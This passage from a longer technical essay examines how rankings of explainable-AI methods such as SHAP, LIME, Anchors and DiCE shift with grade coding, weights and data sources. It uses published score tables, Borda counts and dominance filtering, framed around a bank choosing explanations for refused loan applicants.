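Sovrano and colleagues didn't test this, but anyone can, using their published grades. The last column below shows a recalculation with the lowest grade coded as 0.1 instead of 0.2 and the others unchanged. The grades stay in the same order, and 0.1 is arguably closer to the meaning of "not exhibited".

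| Method | Only relevant inputs | No omissions | Stability | Resists manipulation | Sparsity | Score with lowest grade as 0.2 | Score with lowest grade as 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Anchors | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.678 | 0.656 |
| RuleSHAP | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| CEM | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.667 | 0.644 |
| DiCE | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.667 | 0.644 |
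| ICE | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.567 | 0.567 |
| RuleFit | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.533 | 0.533 |
| Decision trees | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.456 | 0.433 |
| LIME | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.400 | 0.367 |

Anchors drops below RuleSHAP, so a bank looking for the second-best method would choose differently even though no assessor changed a grade. Any evenly spaced coding, such as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, would have kept Anchors second, so its rank depends on assuming that the gaps between grades are equal.

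SHAP's first place doesn't depend on that assumption. Let a, b, c, d and e stand for the values of grades 1 to 5, with each larger than the one before. Three times SHAP's score is then e + d + c, and its lead over each of its closest rivals, also multiplied by three, is:

SHAP − RuleSHAP = e − c

SHAP − Anchors = (d − a)/2 + (c − a)/6

SHAP − CEM or DiCE = (e − d)/3 + (e − a)/6 + (c − a)/2

Every bracket is positive whatever the gaps are, and so is e − c. The other four methods don't beat SHAP on any of the five properties, so no coding can put them ahead of it. Totals of ordinal grades can therefore support some conclusions but not others, and a little algebra is enough to find out which.

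This proof assumes that the weights are already set and that a given grade is worth the same on every property. If sparsity counted for half the score instead of a third, and faithfulness and robustness for a quarter each, Anchors would beat SHAP by 0.76 to 0.75 under the original coding.

The proof also assumes that SHAP's grades are right. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues rate feature attribution low for stability, whereas Sovrano and colleagues give SHAP a 4. If that grade were 1, SHAP's score would fall to 0.67, just behind Anchors, so its lead depends more on this grade than on any choice of coding.

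Sovrano and colleagues tested how much the results depend on the legal weights. They raised or lowered the weights by up to 0.2, keeping them between 0 and 1. The order of methods within each group of properties stayed the same, so they concluded that the scores were robust. But they did not vary the grades, the gaps between grades or the equal weighting of the three groups.

It was also a weak test, because adding the same amount to equal weights doesn't change a weighted average. For Article 86, it can change only the relative weights of stability and resistance to manipulation. Even so, the overall order can change. Raising the weights by 0.2, capped at 1, takes CEM and DiCE to 0.68 and leaves RuleSHAP in fifth place at 0.67.

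### An average of accuracy, fidelity, sparsity and trust

A composite score also depends on where its inputs come from. *Explainable person–job recommendations* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 85 studies on explaining systems that match people to jobs. It compares six types of method by averaging four numbers, each between 0 and 1. These include accuracy, which is based on how often a suitable match appears among the top ten recommendations, and fidelity, which means faithfulness.

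| Method | Accuracy | Fidelity | Sparsity | User trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanations | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| LIME | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Neural network using a knowledge graph | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Attention-based models | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
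| SHAP | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

The arithmetic is right, but neither the table nor the text introducing it names a study, a data set or a group of users for any of the 24 inputs. A reader can't find out who trusted LIME completely, or what they were using it for. Tang and colleagues say future reviews could standardise fidelity scores across studies, which makes it less clear how they put these scores on a common scale. The averages shouldn't influence anyone's choice of method until the inputs have a source.

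The average would be hard to interpret even with good inputs, because the accuracy column compares different things. Accuracy is a property of the model that recommends the jobs. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods normally explain a recommendation after the model has made it, so they can't make it more accurate. But an explainable boosting machine is itself the model that makes the recommendation.

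Adding trust to fidelity is riskier. Even placebo explanations can satisfy people, so an average that includes trust can give a high score to an explanation that is persuasive but wrong. In this table, LIME has lower fidelity than SHAP, but its trust and sparsity scores put it well ahead overall. SHAP would overtake LIME only if fidelity had more than about 54% of the weight, with the rest divided equally.

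Sovrano and colleagues' grades put the two methods in the opposite order, with 0.80 for SHAP and 0.40 for LIME. Both teams rate SHAP as more faithful. But Sovrano and colleagues don't count trust, and they grade the two methods equally on sparsity, while Tang and colleagues give LIME 0.90 and SHAP 0.50. A bank that saw only the totals might think the teams disagreed about how accurately the methods describe a model.

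### Weights that change with the purpose

Even with better data, no single set of weights would be correct, because people need different things from explanations at different times. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, asked 35 experts to rate from 1 to 5 how important 12 qualities of explanations are for purposes such as improving a model, supporting a decision and auditing. The table shows some of their average ratings, with each quality's rank among the 12.

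| Quality | Supporting a decision | Auditing a model |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.14 (3rd) | 4.54 (1st) |
| Completeness | 3.11 (12th) | 4.37 (3rd) |
| Comprehensibility | 3.97 (5th) | 3.49 (7th) |
| Actionability | 3.91 (6th) | 3.06 (8th) |
| Personalisation | 3.43 (8th) | 2.57 (11th) |

Completeness ranked last for supporting a decision and third for auditing. One expert explained that it matters for understanding the whole system, which is usually unnecessary for a single decision. In the bank, a credit officer could assess one application without a complete account of the model, but an auditor looking for discrimination would need one.

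Each expert answered questions about one of five applications, including loans, hiring and medical diagnosis. The ratings varied significantly with the purpose of the explanation but not with the application. That is weak evidence that applications don't matter, because only about seven experts considered each one. But the variation with purpose suggests that a bank shouldn't assume one set of weights will suit all its staff just because they all work on loans.

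Like Sovrano and colleagues' scores, these averages treat the gaps between ratings as equal. To check whether this mattered, Liao and colleagues repeated the analysis with a statistical model designed for ordered answers and found largely the same patterns.

They suggest using the ratings as weights to calculate a separate total for each purpose. Suppose the bank scores a full SHAP chart 1.0 for completeness and 0.5 for comprehensibility, and a short rule 0.5 for completeness and 1.0 for comprehensibility. With the experts' ratings for decision support as weights, the rule scores higher, 0.78 to 0.72. With their ratings for auditing, the chart scores higher by the same margin. Both rankings are reasonable, but averaging the totals would produce a tie, which would not help the credit officer or the auditor choose between the two explanations.

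The weights also depend on whom the researchers ask. Liao and colleagues put similar questions to 32 people recruited online as potential users of an AI investment adviser. For adjusting how a system behaves, these users rated personalisation 4.09, while the experts rated it 2.94. For supporting a decision, the users ranked compactness last of the 12 qualities, yet sparsity, a closely related property, makes up a third of the Article 86 score. A legal requirement needn't match what investors want, but a bank that adopted the legal weights could give its customers explanations that favour a quality they care little about.

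Liao and colleagues recommend caution with the numbers, because their samples were small and people's opinions about what they need may not match what helps them. They also left out contesting a decision as a purpose, which is one of the main reasons a refused applicant might want an explanation, so the bank would have to ask its applicants what they need.

### Ten formulas and a vote

Someone who doubts a single formula could use several and see whether they agree. The tool described in *A Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Approach for the Selection of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) applies ten formulas. The user first narrows a list of 113 explanation methods by features such as the type of data they accept, then supplies scores and weights for the remaining methods. Each formula produces a ranking, and the tool combines the rankings with a Borda count, which gives a method one point for every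 method ranked below it.

The ten formulas differ in how far they let strengths make up for weaknesses. The simplest is a weighted sum, which the paper describes as fully compensatory, meaning that a high score on one criterion can offset a low one on another. Under another formula, VIKOR, a method's rank also depends on how badly it does on its worst criterion. If a method ranks well under the weighted sum but badly under VIKOR, the user has good reason to look for a serious weakness.

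In one demonstration, 70 people aged 18 to 22 rated LIME, SHAP and GradCAM explanations of a model that detects hateful images. They scored each method from 1 to 7 on five qualities, including understandability and trustworthiness. The researchers then varied the formula and weights used to combine the ratings, and LIME came first in 98.5% of these tests. It is therefore unlikely that LIME won because of an odd formula. But all the formulas used the same ratings, so their agreement can't show whether LIME helped people understand the model. In another demonstration, on a different task, a version of SHAP won 94.3% of the tests.

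Ranks avoid assuming equal gaps between the original scores, which is one reason Klein and colleagues used them in LATEC. Adding up ranks brings back a similar assumption, because a Borda count, which gives a method one point for each method it beats on a property, treats the gaps between neighbouring places as equal. It can also change the order of two methods when other methods join the comparison. If SHAP beats DiCE on two properties and loses on a third, SHAP wins by two points to one. If two more methods are then added that do worse than both on the first two properties but fall between them on the third, SHAP's points become 3, 3 and 0, and DiCE's become 2, 2 and 3, so DiCE wins by seven to six.

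### Filters and dominance

The bank can often choose a method without adding up ticks and grades. It can start by ruling out any method that lacks an essential property, however good the method is otherwise. If the bank's model is a random forest, this rules out DiCE, which fails on compatibility.

After filtering, the bank can check whether any method dominates another, meaning it is at least as good on every property and better on at least one. This requires only the order of the grades, so the gaps between them don't matter. The weights don't matter either, as long as they are all positive.

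In the bank's table, SHAP dominates LIME because it has every tick that LIME has and also gives the same result on every run. It dominates Anchors for the same reason, and because it keeps the model's cut-offs private. SHAP doesn't dominate DiCE, which is better at providing remedies, and DiCE doesn't dominate SHAP. SHAP and DiCE are therefore the only methods that no other method dominates, and they are the pair the bank chose for its letter. Counting ticks would have tied DiCE with Anchors for last place.

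Filters and dominance can also simplify the Article 86 comparison. On its five properties, SHAP dominates RuleSHAP, ICE, RuleFit, decision trees and LIME. It doesn't dominate Anchors, CEM and DiCE, because they have better grades for sparsity. But all three have a 1 for stability, which is a mandatory property, so a company that required at least a 3 for it would rule them out and be left with SHAP. This is a better argument for SHAP than its score of 0.80, because a reader can see exactly what it depends on. If the reader accepts Kathirgamanathan and colleagues' low grade for SHAP's stability instead, SHAP fails the filter too, and the choice would be RuleSHAP, which dominates the other two methods that pass.

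Dehghani, Thakker and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices*, build a similar procedure for running explanation methods on very small computers, such as those in portable medical devices. They first remove methods that the device can't run, for example because it has too little memory. They then compare the remaining versions on fidelity F, stability S and cost C. Version i dominates version j if:

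F(i) ≥ F(j), S(i) ≥ S(j) and C(i) ≤ C(j)

with at least one of these differences being strict. The weights that balance fidelity, stability and cost against one another come in only at the end, to rank the versions that nothing dominates. For a clinical user, fidelity has 45% of the weight, stability 40% and cost 15%. For a user who cares most about running on a small device, cost has 60%. A poor choice of these final weights can do only limited damage, because it can't select a version that another one dominates.

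Calculating each row still requires judgement. The cost row is a weighted sum, with 85% of the weight on running time and 15% on memory. Dehghani and colleagues also calculate fidelity as an equal average of three measures, including the deletion and insertion scores, which can favour different methods. The comparison uses only this average, so it doesn't show when a version wins on one measure and loses on another. They could keep the three measures separate, but fewer versions would then dominate others.

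The number of properties compared greatly affects how many methods are dominated. On the five properties for Article 86, SHAP dominates five of the other eight methods. On all seven of Sovrano and colleagues' properties, it dominates only LIME. Six of their ten methods are not dominated by any other on the full set, because each is best on some property or has a combination of strengths that no other method matches. Someone who favours a method can usually keep it from being dominated by adding a property on which it ranks first.

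Dominance can also depend on differences too small to matter. Dehghani and colleagues timed a basic heatmap method on batches of 16 images and found that one variant took about 0.01 milliseconds longer. The basic method's own time varied from 43.2 to 45.4 milliseconds across three sets of measurements. A strict comparison would count the variant as slower, but no user would notice. The bank should decide how large a difference must be to count, and treat anything smaller as a tie.

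The same approach works for choosing between individual explanations. Stepka, Lango and Stefanowski (2024) collect counterfactuals from several generators and use dominance to narrow them down. If one remedy requires the applicant to earn $10,000 more, and another requires the same raise and a better credit score, the bank can discard the second. It can't discard a remedy that requires only a better credit score, since some applicants would find that easier. Stepka and colleagues then pick the remaining counterfactual closest to an ideal point, which again requires a way to compare distances on different measures. The bank could instead show the applicant both remaining remedies.

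If SHAP were unavailable and the bank had to decide between Anchors and RuleSHAP, it would have to choose between the shorter explanations Anchors gives and the more stable ones RuleSHAP gives. The bank could write that it chose RuleSHAP because two applicants with the same details should get the same reasons, even if the letter is longer. An applicant or a regulator could dispute that reason, but would find it hard to dispute a score of 0.667 against 0.656.
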